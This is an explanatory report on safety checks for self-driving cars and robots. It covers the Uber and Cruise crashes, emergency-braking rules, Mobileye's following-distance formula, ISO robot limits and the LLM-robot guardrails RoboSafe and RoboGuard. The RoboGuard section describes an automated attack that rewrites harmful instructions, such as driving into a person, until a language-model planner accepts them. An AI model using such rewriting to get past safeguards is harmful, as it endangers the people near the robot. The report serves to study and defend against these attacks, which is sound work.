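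Volvo later simulated how its own system would have responded, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The system would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact, only slightly earlier than Uber's software recognised the emergency. In 17 variations, the car slowed enough for her to get out of the way, and in the other three it hit her at under 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so these results are optimistic. In independent tests on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, a standard XC90 either stopped in time or slowed down considerably.

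The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, with Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. It also concluded that Uber had increased the risk by switching off Volvo's system without replacing all of its functions. Uber later solved both technical obstacles by moving its radars to another frequency and working with Volvo to decide which system's braking command takes priority in which circumstances. It also removed the one-second delay, allowed braking to build up four times as fast, and let the software brake hard even when braking could only reduce the force of a crash.

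Uber reported no increase in false alarms after these changes, but this is weak evidence that the original worry was unfounded, because by then the company was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. At the time of the crash it was testing at up to 45 mph, where needless hard braking is more dangerous for the traffic behind.

### False braking in ordinary cars

A false block here makes the car brake hard for nothing, and the driver behind may run into it. At higher speeds, some needless braking is very hard to avoid. To stop before hitting a stationary vehicle, a car with speed $v$ and maximum braking $a$ must start braking while the time to collision is at least $v/2a$. With $a = 8$ m/s², this is about 0.9 seconds at 31 mph and 1.7 seconds at 62 mph. A driver who swerves at 5 m/s² can move two metres sideways in about 0.9 seconds at either speed. At 62 mph, the system therefore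 has to brake while an attentive driver could still safely steer around the obstacle, and it can't determine whether the driver is about to do so. If it waits until steering can no longer avoid the obstacle, it will brake too late to prevent the crash.

After complaints about false braking, the US regulator NHTSA opened an investigation in 2022 into unexpected deceleration in about 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA closed it in July 2026 without finding a serious hazard. NHTSA had 300 reports when it opened the case. Tesla changed its software in early 2022, and new reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA also said that the cars stayed in their lanes and that the gap to the vehicle behind didn't shrink enough to cause a collision.

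The fall in complaints is large enough to suggest a real improvement, although drivers do not report every incident and some may stop reporting a problem they have got used to. The figures also cover only needless braking. A manufacturer can reduce it by making the system slower to react, but the system could then miss more real emergencies, which these complaints would not show.

### The US rule on emergency braking

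Nearly all new cars in the United States already have emergency braking, but FMVSS 127, a rule NHTSA issued in May 2024, would set a much higher standard. It requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The brakes must also come on at up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 mph for a pedestrian (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). NHTSA estimates that the rule would prevent at least 360 deaths and over 24,000 injuries each year.

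The rule, the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), also covers false blocks, with two tests for false activation. The car must not brake sharply when it drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers a trench in the road, or when it drives between two parked cars. Both tests are sensible because a steel plate reflects radar strongly and parked cars are close to the car's path without being in it. But passing them on a track doesn't show how often a car will brake needlessly over years of ordinary driving, and a manufacturer could tune its system to pass both.

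The head of the carmakers' US trade association said the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers", and the association challenged it in court in January 2025. The case has been on hold since February 2025 while the government reviews the rule.

On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. Its announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, cites preliminary tests in which cars from the 2025 model year could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. NHTSA is also asking for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking. Safety campaigners oppose the delay. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which calls the delay unnecessary.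 The group also finds it hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to speed up the deployment of driverless cars, since these also rely on automatic braking. Despite the announcement's title, the extension is only a proposal, and the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts a final rule.

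## Trajectory checks and fallback manoeuvres in driverless and production cars

A rule based on time to collision misses a car that follows too closely at the same speed as the car in front, even though it could not stop in time if the car in front braked hard. To catch this, a check has to account for what could happen over the next few seconds. A driverless car already has much of the information needed, because its software plans a path before it steers.

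### What code can test in a planned path

A planned path is a list of positions with times, for example one for every tenth of a second over the next five seconds. Code can use the spacing of the points to calculate the speed, acceleration and curvature the path requires, and compare them with what the tyres can deliver. It can also compare the points with a map to see whether the car would cross a lane edge, run a red light or break the speed limit. In the earlier example of openpilot mistaking tar for a lane marking, a path check could find that the car would reach the edge of its lane in 1.9 seconds, but only if it gets the edge's position from a map or another sensor rather than from the network that made the mistake.

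Other road users are harder to handle because they move. At each point on the planned path, the code can compare the car's outline with the predicted outlines of other road users at that moment, and reject the path if any of them overlaps the car. The check is only as reliable as the prediction. A prediction that assumes constant speed and direction fails as soon as someone brakes. A neural network trained on recorded traffic predicts better on average, but it makes the check depend on a learned component again. Alternatively, the code can assume that others behave in the worst way that is reasonably likely, and test whether the car could still avoid a collision.

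### Mobileye's formula for following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver assistance and self-driving company Mobileye, take this last approach in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They propose a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), partly because test driving alone cannot establish safety. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours. To show that a driverless car is a thousand times safer, a company would need about 30 billion miles of driving, and would have to start again after every change to the planning software.

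RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics. A car should not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly, insist on its right of way or drive carelessly where it can't see, and it should avoid any accident that it can avoid without causing another. For the first rule, the car behind must keep at least this distance:

$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}\right\}$$

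| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| $v_r$ | speed of the car behind | 25 m/s (56 mph) |
| $v_f$ | speed of the car in front | 25 m/s |
| $\rho$ | response time before the car behind starts to brake | 0.5 s |
| $a_{\text{max,accel}}$ | highest acceleration of the car behind during the response time | 2.9 m/s² (0.3 g) |
| $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ | braking that the car behind is certain to achieve | 5.9 m/s² (0.6 g) |
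| $a_{\text{max,brake}}$ | hardest braking expected of the car in front | 9.8 m/s² (1 g) |

The formula describes an emergency in which the car in front brakes as hard as it can while the car behind is still accelerating. In the example, the car behind covers 12.9 metres during its response time and 59.5 metres while it brakes. The car in front needs 31.9 metres to stop, so the gap must be at least 40.5 metres, or about 1.6 seconds of driving. A car following at two metres breaks the rule badly, even though the closing speed is zero.

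RSS also specifies the fallback. When the distance becomes too short, the car may continue for the response time $\rho$, within the acceleration limit, and must then brake at $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ or harder until the distance is safe again. If it has stopped and the distance is still too short, it must stay stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following these rules never hits the car in front, as long as the other car doesn't reverse or brake harder than $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. The software can check each nearby vehicle separately and apply the strictest result, so computation grows in proportion to the number of vehicles. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) adds a proof of the rule for motion along a lane, checked with the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

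### The assumptions behind the proof

The distance depends strongly on the chosen values. Raising the response time from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds increases the distance in the example from 40.5 to 82 metres. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019), a review that Intel funded and an Intel employee co-wrote, found that the braking values matter even more. With the other values as in the example, a car that can count on braking at 1 g needs 17 metres, one that can count on 0.3 g needs 100, and one on ice, with 0.05 g, needs 695.

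No single setting suits all of these conditions. A rule that always assumed ice would inconvenience other drivers by leaving a gap of more than half a kilometre on a dry summer day, and the guarantee would fail on ice if the rule always assumed a dry road. Koopman and colleagues therefore propose dividing the car's operating domain, the conditions under which it is designed to work, into many small parts with separate values, such as a flat dry motorway or a hill that may have ice. The proof then holds within each part, but the software can still choose the wrong one. For example, a car might leave a gap that is generous for a dry road and then meet ice halfway through an emergency stop.

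The review also found that the formula can miss a collision that happens before the cars stop, because it compares only their stopping positions. If both cars are travelling at 25 m/s, and the car behind can brake at 1 g but the one in front only at 0.3 g, the car behind stops so much sooner that the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the car behind would hit the other car during its response time, so it needs a gap of about 1.4 metres. The original proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the car in front brakes harder. Koopman and colleagues add a second calculation to cover it.

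Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the braking assumption can fail. A car that hits a boulder stops faster than any brakes could stop it, and the car behind may then run into it. To cover this case, the rule would have to assume that every car in front could stop instantly, which would raise the distance in the example from 40.5 metres to 72. They argue that traffic could not flow normally under such a rule and that regulators should decide which assumptions are reasonable. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) defends RSS in the same way, arguing that a guarantee for every situation would require the car to assume the strongest braking of any vehicle in the world.

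This is a fair reply, since human drivers also rely on others to behave reasonably. But the RSS proof then shows only that the car will not *cause* an accident, and what counts as "cause" depends on the values that a regulator picks. A lower value for $a_{\text{max,brake}}$ permits shorter gaps and leads to more crashes in which the car behind is, by definition, not at fault.

When RSS checks a neural network, its most important assumption is that perception is correct, because the formula takes distances and speeds as given. In the openpilot experiments, the false estimate put a slower car at 58 metres when it was actually 20 metres away. With the example's response time and braking values, a car at 50 mph behind one at 30 mph needs a gap of about 51 metres, so RSS would approve the false distance and reject the true one.

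Mobileye sets a separate maximum failure rate for perception. It uses one perception system with only cameras and another with radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. According to Mobileye, the probability that both miss an object is the product of the two individual probabilities. If each misses one critical object in 10,000, both would miss one in 100 million. This holds only if the failures are independent, and some conditions, such as heavy rain, make objects harder for both cameras and lidar to detect. The true probability is therefore likely to be higher than the product, by an amount this calculation can't determine.

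### NVIDIA's classical stack in the Mercedes CLA

Mobileye has published its main rule in full, but other companies disclose much less about the checks in their cars. NVIDIA supplies the driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, a production car whose level 2 system requires the driver to supervise. An "end-to-end" neural network does the core driving, turning sensor data into driving decisions without separate hand-designed stages. A "parallel classical safety stack" runs beside it and adds what NVIDIA calls redundancy, guardrails and fail-safe checks.

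NVIDIA plans to use the same pairing without a supervising driver. In *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*, Soares describes a version for level 4 robotaxis, which drive themselves within a defined operating domain and can't count on a person to take over. The classical stack is there "to keep the vehicle operating within safe boundaries".

NVIDIA doesn't explain in these announcements what the boundaries are, which stack prevails when the two disagree, what the car does then, or whether the classical stack has its own perception. The last omission matters most. A classical stack that detects obstacles independently could catch a lorry that the main network has missed, as the independent distance reading did in the emergency braking experiments, but one that relies on the network's list of objects could not, however carefully engineers wrote its rules. "Classical"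 suggests hand-written code but doesn't rule out learned parts.

### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes how the company's driverless robotaxis use a generative model to propose trajectories, meaning paths with times, and a separate onboard layer to verify them before they reach the car's controls. The model also produces a compact description of the scene, with objects, their attributes and the road layout, which Waymo says makes it possible to validate the model's output while the car is driving. A purely end-to-end network that outputs only a steering angle would give the validation layer much less information to check.

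Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) says the layer checks every proposed trajectory against "hard physics-based constraints and traffic laws" and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. But Waymo also calls the layer "AI-based" and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties, and reasoning "inspired by Generative AI".

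These statements are compatible, because a fixed limit can apply to a learned quantity. Engineers can write a test that lateral acceleration stays below a certain value entirely by hand, because it needs only the planned path. A collision test needs predictions of where others will be, which Waymo's main model makes with a neural network. Traffic law is harder still. "Stop at a red light" is easy to write as a rule once the car knows the colour of the light, but "give way when necessary" requires a judgement about what the other driver will do. Reinforcement learning could be useful for that kind of judgement.

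Waymo's layer is therefore best described as a mixture of learned and hand-written checks, and only the part that compares the path with fixed limits clearly counts as hand-written. "Hard" refers to the layer's authority to block a path, which a learned monitor can also have. Waymo doesn't disclose how much of the decision is learned, which limits apply or what the car does after a rejection. Waymo says the main model supplies some of the signals for validation, and a layer that used only those signals would be exposed to shared-input failures.

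Waymo presents the layer as essential. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that purely end-to-end systems can't meet the company's safety bar at the scale it operates at. Waymo has tried such systems and has more driverless experience than almost anyone, so its opinion deserves weight. As Axios points out, it also has a commercial interest in high standards that newer rivals would struggle to meet, and it has published no test results that would let outsiders judge the claim.

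### How a fallback dragged a pedestrian

After the validation layer rejects a path, a driverless car usually has to reach what the industry calls a *minimal risk condition*, such as standing at the side of the road. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, seriously injured a pedestrian while trying to reach a minimal risk condition. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why, and filed Exponent's report, with many redactions, with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024).

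The pedestrian, crossing against the signal, had passed through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the next one when a human-driven Nissan hit her at about 22 mph. The impact threw her into the robotaxi's path 0.78 seconds before it reached her. The robotaxi slowed from 19.1 to 18.6 mph before it hit her, and its left front wheel ran over her. It stopped 1.78 seconds after first touching her. About a twentieth of a second later it set off again and dragged her roughly 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

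Exponent traced the second movement to an error about where the car had hit her. Cruise's collision detection system chose a response according to the type of object, the side of the impact and its likely severity. It determined the side from the object's last position in the tracking data. But the pedestrian was lying on the ground close to the car, where the lidar could hardly detect her. Only one raised leg was in view, bent towards the next lane. The tracking data put her beside the car instead of in front of it, so the system recorded a side impact.

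After a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. For a side impact, the system used the milder "outermost lane stop", which takes the car out of traffic. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not classify the position as a stopping place and drove on to find another.

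The network's failure to recognise a person had no effect on the choice of manoeuvre, because after a collision Cruise's system treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a pedestrian. That was a sensible precaution, but the system got the pedestrian's position wrong. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so the code did what its designers intended with false information. This was a shared-input failure in the fallback, because the tracking data that failed to locate the pedestrian also determined what the car did after hitting her.

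The car stopped because of a much simpler check, which compared how far its wheels had turned. The pedestrian's body was resisting the car, so the left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, and the software treated the mismatch as a loss of driving ability. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. The check worked, although it had nothing to do with pedestrians, because its measurement didn't depend on the lidar or the map. But it was slow. The car entered the degraded state 5.8 seconds after the first impact and took another three seconds to stop.

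### What would have prevented it

The RSS rule that a stopped car must not set off in a dangerous situation fits the case well, but it would not have helped if the car had applied it to the same tracking data. After the impact, the software briefly detected the pedestrian's legs but neither classified nor tracked them, so the tracking data would not have included the person under the car.

The dragging would not have happened under a cruder rule that kept the car still, after hitting anything that might be a person, until a human had looked. Cruise's remote operators connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over by then. Koopman argues that even a brief wait for them would have been justified. Waiting blocks a lane, sometimes after a harmless bump, and can delay an ambulance. Koopman suggests that earlier criticism of stranded robotaxis may have pushed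 Cruise towards clearing the road quickly. Still, waiting without need is a far less serious error than dragging someone, because the car can move a minute later but the dragging can't be undone. The term "minimal risk condition" may have obscured this difference. Koopman points out that it refers only to a stable stop that should reduce the risk of a crash, and doesn't guarantee that stopping there, or driving there, carries the least risk.

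The path planning before the crash had gaps too. The robotaxi sped up while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because a neural network predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Its predictions for her and the Nissan then became consistent with a collision between them, but the software did not consider collisions between other road users. A check that compares the robotaxi with one other road user at a time, as RSS does for following distance, would probably also miss such a collision.

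It is less clear whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her. Exponent wrote in its summary that this may not have been possible, but Koopman cites a calculation in the same report that braking immediately when she entered the lane would have avoided contact. She was then about 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead of the car, which was travelling at 18.4 mph. At that speed, a car braking at 8 m/s² stops in 4.2 metres, so the robotaxi had to start braking within about 0.3 seconds. Few human drivers could react that quickly, though a computer might. The robotaxi took about half a second just to send its braking command.

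In the Uber crash, the software suppressed necessary braking, whereas Cruise's software carried out a manoeuvre that it shouldn't have. A designer can't make a fallback safe just by making the car act more or less readily.

### How often the checks intervene or err

In these documents, Waymo, NVIDIA and Mobileye don't report how often their checks reject a planned path, miss a failure or block a safe path. Waymo does report that its cars have more than ten times fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, but the model, sensors, maps and validation layer all contribute to that result. To isolate the layer's share, Waymo would have to replay the rejected paths in simulation and count how many would have ended in a crash. It has the simulator to do this. Mobileye's *AV Safety* says that the testing organisation TÜV SÜD certified the company's safety approach for level 4 in May 2026,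 but this certification doesn't show how many crashes the checks prevent.

Cruise did publish one figure, for a failure of its fallback manoeuvre. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covers the software in 950 cars, estimates that the flaw could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise based the estimate on past driving data and simulations, and it developed an update that would have kept the car still in the October crash. Over the 200 million miles that Waymo's cars have driven, the estimated rate would mean two to 20 such collisions. The range is wide, and the estimate covers only a flaw that Cruise already knew about.

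## Distance, speed and task rules around robots

A robot arm bolted to a factory floor can usually stop where it is, so its fallback is much simpler than that of a car in traffic, which often has no safe place to stop. The rules for robots near people are also older and better established. They concern distances, speeds and forces, which engineers can measure whatever software moves the arm. That software may now be a *learned policy*, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction such as "clear the table" into movements.

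The main rules are in ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, and ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a space with people. ISO (2025) has since moved most of the specification into Part 2 of ISO 10218. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that the formula for the minimum distance is now binding, while the limits on permitted contact are in an annex for guidance.

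### How far away the robot must stay

In *speed and separation monitoring*, a sensor measures the distance between a person and the robot, and the robot slows down or stops when the distance gets too short. The minimum is

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r,$$

where $S_p$ is the shortest distance allowed between a person and any dangerous moving part. Suppose an arm is moving straight towards a person at 1.5 m/s, and needs 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to brake to a standstill.

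| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $S_h$ | distance the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 m/s × 0.4 s = 0.64 m |
| $S_r$ | distance the robot moves before it starts to brake | 1.5 m/s × 0.1 s = 0.15 m |
| $S_s$ | distance the robot moves while braking | ½ × 1.5 m/s × 0.3 s = 0.225 m |
| $C$ | how far a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it | 8 × (40 − 14) mm = 0.208 m |
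| $Z_d$ | uncertainty about the person's position | 0.10 m |
| $Z_r$ | uncertainty about the robot's position | 0.02 m |

The total is 1.34 metres. The walking speed of 1.6 m/s is the default when nothing measures how fast the person is moving. The formula for $C$ applies to light-beam sensors, and the 40 mm in it is the size of the smallest object the sensor reliably detects. The other values are illustrative.

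Almost half the minimum distance comes from the person's movement, so slowing the robot helps mainly because it stops sooner. When the robot moves at 0.25 m/s, with the same braking, the minimum falls to 0.60 metres, of which the robot's movement accounts for only 3 centimetres.

*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a typical response to an approaching person. A laser scanner monitors an inner "protective field" and an outer "warning field". The robot runs at full speed while both are empty and stops when someone enters the inner one. When someone is only in the outer field, the robot's speed is proportional to their distance from the inner boundary. With boundaries at 1.4 and 2.4 metres, for example, the robot would run at half speed when a person is 1.9 metres away.

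Like Mobileye's rule for following distance, the formula depends on accurate inputs. Someone running at 3 m/s covers 1.2 metres in the 0.4 seconds that the example allows, and could reach the arm before it stopped. Errors in the robot's figures can also make the distance too short. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a minimum of 0.236 metres, before adding $C$ and $Z_d$, for an arm that moves at up to 5 m/s and stops within 0.1 seconds. It assumes a stopping distance of 0.05 metres, but an arm that brakes evenly from 5 m/s in that time travels 0.25 metres. The minimum at full speed should therefore be at least 0.44 metres.

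Reaction time is critical for fast arms. According to Robotics 24/7's *Mantis Robotics achieves safety certification for fenceless, high-speed industrial robot*, the certified MR-1 arm can move at up to 10 m/s and adjusts its speed around people. At 10 m/s, each tenth of a second of reaction time adds a metre to $S_r$ alone.

### How hard the robot may touch someone

A minimum distance doesn't work when a person and a robot have to work on the same part. For such tasks the standard has a second method, *power and force limiting*, which permits contact but limits how much it can hurt. According to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, unintended contact must not go beyond the onset of pain. ISO lists separate limits on force and pressure for 29 regions of the body.

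A force limit also restricts speed. If the body part behaves like a spring with stiffness $k$, and the collision involves an effective mass $m$, the spring absorbs the energy of the impact when $F^2/2k = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$. The highest speed that keeps the force below $F$ is therefore

$$v = \frac{F}{\sqrt{mk}}.$$

With illustrative values of 150 newtons, 4 kg and 30,000 N/m, the speed is 0.43 m/s. If the mass doubles, for instance because the arm is carrying something heavy, the speed falls to 0.31 m/s.

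This calculation applies to an impact, after which the person can pull away. If the robot traps a hand against a table, the force builds up slowly and stays constant once the robot has stopped. Stopping is a poor fallback in that case unless the force is already low or the robot can release the hand. The standard therefore treats impact and clamping separately.

The limits in ISO/TS 15066 are roughly right, but not exact. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, researchers pressed on volunteers and found that pain started below the limits and became unbearable only above them. Even among those who reached their maximum, very few had bruises, and these were minor. A robot that obeys the limits may therefore hurt someone slightly but is unlikely to injure them, as long as it touches them with a blunt surface.

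### What the safety controller leaves to the policy

Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, combined the two methods on a KUKA arm that tightened screws on an engine block while a worker did other jobs nearby. One program planned the arm's path, and another computed the distance from the worker to a box drawn around the arm. When the distance became too short, a safety PLC, an industrial computer built for reliable control, slowed the arm to a speed at which contact was permitted. Bricher and Müller had found the permitted speeds by measuring the force and pressure of collisions at five speeds, ten times each.

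The path in this experiment was planned in advance, but the distance check would work the same way if a neural network chose the path, because the check uses only positions and speeds. The network would still decide everything else, including which object to pick up, how to hold it and where to put it.

The force limits are harder to apply to learned policies. The 2025 standard requires integrators, the companies that install robots, to measure contact forces, and Hartmann and colleagues note that integrators choose the critical points from experience. This is feasible for an arm that repeats one path. An arm controlled by a learned policy might approach from an angle that nobody tested, or trap a hand against a surface it was never expected to go near. An integrator would have to restrict where the arm can go, or set its speed for the worst possible contact anywhere within its reach.

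Bricher and Müller used neural networks to find the worker. A laser scanner cannot distinguish a person from a trolley, so it slows the robot for both, and it cannot distinguish a hand from a head. With the best network, the job took over 15% less time than with a scanner, though they tested only one worker on one task. But the networks' delay added up to 1.4 metres to the minimum distance, and depth errors could exceed half a metre when the person was more than five metres from the camera. In some poses, one of the networks did not detect the person at all. The PLC can't correct a missed detection, because it only passes on the network's result reliably. Bricher and Müller describe their work as a feasibility study, not a certified safety system.

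Companies are now trying to certify this kind of perception. In June 2026, NVIDIA launched Halos for Robotics, a safety system for robots that use AI foundation models, which are large networks trained for many tasks. IoT M2M Council's *NVIDIA Halos safety system for IIoT physical AI* reports that Agility Robotics is the first company to build it into a robot, the humanoid Digit, which works in warehouses for customers including Amazon. Agility is using it to meet two functional safety standards for Digit's human-detection software. Certification would be evidence that Digit detects people dependably, but would not cover whether it handles objects sensibly.

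### Hazards that have no speed or force

A robot can obey every limit described so far and still do harm. It can slowly pour a glass of water over a running laptop with nobody in the room, or hand someone a knife blade first at walking pace or slower. A handover requires the robot to come within reach, so the minimum distance can't apply, and the force may be tiny. Ten newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water, is harmless spread over a pad of 10 cm², but the pressure is ten thousand times higher at a knife point of 0.1 mm². A pressure limit could cover this only if the controller had information about what the robot was holding and which way it pointed.

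*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary* (2026) calls the two problems "action safety", which concerns physical limits, and "decision safety", which concerns whether an action is appropriate in its context. ISO's standard partly covers decision safety too. Its introduction contrasts a small but harmful load, a hot metal bolt, with a large harmless one, a box of paper tissues, and the standard includes the workpieces in what an integrator must assess. ISO/TS 15066 also forbids sharp shapes on the robot's surface.

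But this approach relies on someone who knows the task to assess it before the robot starts work. That is reasonable for an arm that handles the same bolts all year, but it doesn't work for a robot that takes spoken instructions and might pick up a sponge, then a knife, then a full kettle. The ISO standard also excludes household robots, places open to the public and inherently dangerous loads such as acids, so it doesn't cover many of the settings where such a robot would be most useful.

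To cover these hazards, a check needs rules about actions and objects. Such a rule can take the form of a *predicate*, a test that is either true or false for a given action in a given situation. For the laptop, it might be

$$\text{pour}(x, y) \land \text{contains\_liquid}(x) \land \text{electronic}(y) \Rightarrow \text{block}.$$

The logic is trivial to run. The difficulty is writing enough predicates for an ordinary kitchen, and finding out whether $x$ really contains liquid.

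### RoboSafe: a model writes the rules during the task

*RoboSafe* (2025) addresses the first difficulty by having a model write the predicates as the robot works. The robot's planner is a vision-language model, which takes in images and text. Before each action, a second such model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, lists the visible objects and their states and properties, such as whether they are sharp. The software then retrieves the three most relevant cases from a memory of earlier situations, and Gemini uses them to write predicates for the proposed action. A Python interpreter runs these predicates and blocks the action if any detects a risk.

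People contribute very little to the rules directly. The memory starts with eight examples that a language model generated from part of the benchmark SafeAgentBench. During use, the software adds a new case only if its predicates run without errors. This is a weak filter, because a predicate can run and still be wrong, and the software may later retrieve it as an example for new predicates.

Some hazards come from a sequence of actions, like a stove that nobody turns off. At the start of a task, Gemini therefore also writes three kinds of rules about order:

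- a *prerequisite* requires one action before another, such as taking the fork out of the microwave before turning it on;
- an *obligation* requires a follow-up within a set number of steps, such as turning off the stove within two steps;
- an *adjacency* rule requires the follow-up immediately.

When the plan breaks one of these rules, the software inserts the missing action and then returns to the plan. If a stove is already on, this is a better fallback than blocking. However, the limit is in steps, not seconds, and a single step can take a long time if the robot has to cross the house.

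The main tests took place in a simulated household with three planners, all built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The unsafe tasks included putting a fork in the microwave and pouring water on a laptop. The planners carried out 84.11% of these tasks on average without a guardrail and 4.78% with RoboSafe. RoboSafe also reduced completion of safe tasks from 96.22% to 89.00%.

RoboSafe balances safety and task completion better than the alternatives in the same tests. ThinkSafe, an earlier guardrail in which a model judges each action directly, let through 7.56% of the unsafe tasks, but the planners could finish only 24.11% of the safe ones. AgentSpec, which uses rules written by people, preserved slightly more safe tasks than RoboSafe but let through about 66% of the unsafe ones. The 36.8% risk reduction reported in the abstract matches the relative drop from ThinkSafe's 7.56% to RoboSafe's 4.78%, so it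 understates the reduction compared with having no guardrail.

The results were much weaker for hazards that develop over several steps. RoboSafe raised the share of safe plans from 10% to 36.67%, but nearly two-thirds of plans still fell short of the requirements.

The 4.78% also comes from a fairly easy version of the problem, since the unsafe tasks were mostly instructions to do something harmful. RoboSafe receives the instruction, and "pour water on the laptop" is a strong clue. An instruction to water a plant gives no such clue when the plant is next to a laptop, and this kind of accident is more likely in a home where nobody wants to cause damage. The starting examples came from the same benchmark as the tests, so the figure may not hold for unfamiliar hazards.

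A trial of RoboSafe on a small real arm controlled by GPT-4o covered only two tasks, which were to swing a knife around and to drop a wooden cube on a person lying below. RoboSafe stopped the arm both times after it had picked up the object. This shows that the method can run on hardware, but two successes are too few to establish a success rate.

### RoboGuard: a designer writes the rules and a model applies them

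In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) configured RoboGuard, a system developed mainly at the University of Pennsylvania, with three general rules: respect privacy, do not harm anyone and avoid hazardous areas. A designer can replace these rules. For a disaster-response robot, the researchers dropped the privacy rule and added one against obstructing first responders.

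GPT-4o translates the rules into formulas for the robot's current surroundings, using a map of places and objects. If the map contains a construction area, for example, the result might be

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\,\text{goto}(\text{construction\_area}),$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "always" and $\neg$ means "not". Conventional code then checks the whole plan against the formulas and replaces it if it breaks any of them. The copy of GPT-4o that writes the formulas never receives the user's instruction, so a user can't talk it out of a rule.

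Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always satisfies the formulas, but the formulas themselves can be wrong. To prevent a robot from blocking a doorway $a$, their instructions to GPT-4o suggest

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{goto}(a) \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\neg\,\text{goto}(a)\big),$$

where $\mathbf{F}$ means "at some point". The formula sets no deadline. Read literally, it doesn't even require the robot to leave, because any later action other than "go to $a$" satisfies it, including answering a question while standing in the doorway.

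RoboGuard was tested on a wheeled robot instead of an arm, with 70 harmful instructions in three kinds of simulated surroundings. The instructions included blocking an emergency exit, finding a weapon and driving into a person. The robot's planner refused nearly all of them when they were worded plainly, so the main test used an automated attack that rewrites an instruction until the planner accepts it. The attack succeeded in 92.3% of trials without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. The success rate with RoboGuard rose to 5.2% when the attacker had full access to its formulas and map. On the real robot, all 35 attacks succeeded without RoboGuard and none succeeded with it.

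The robot completed every safe task with or without RoboGuard. But the safe tasks were requests such as "Inspect the plant" and "Count the number of chairs in the room", which were not close to breaking any rule. They provide little evidence about false blocks in harder cases, such as bringing a hammer to a carpenter. Ravichandran and colleagues report that RoboGuard's misses included cases of this type, where GPT-4o had to recognise that a hammer can also be a weapon. When they had GPT-4o produce formulas without reasoning in writing first, successful attacks in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%.

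### Where the facts come from

Both systems run their rules as ordinary code, but learned models supply the facts. In RoboSafe, Gemini checks the camera image for a fork in the microwave. If it misses the fork, the predicate runs correctly on wrong input, finds no metal, and lets the microwave start. The planner and the guardrail use different models, which makes them somewhat independent, but neither can detect a fork hidden behind a bowl.

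RoboGuard bases its rules on a map of objects that a neural object detector builds as the robot moves. In one trial, a user told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map had no people in it yet, so RoboGuard had nothing to forbid and let the robot explore. Once the detector had added a person, RoboGuard generated a rule that kept the robot away. If the detector had never recognised the person, RoboGuard would not have generated that rule. A laser scanner would still have measured the distance to an obstacle, which is a strong reason to keep physical limits running underneath rules that depend on recognising objects.

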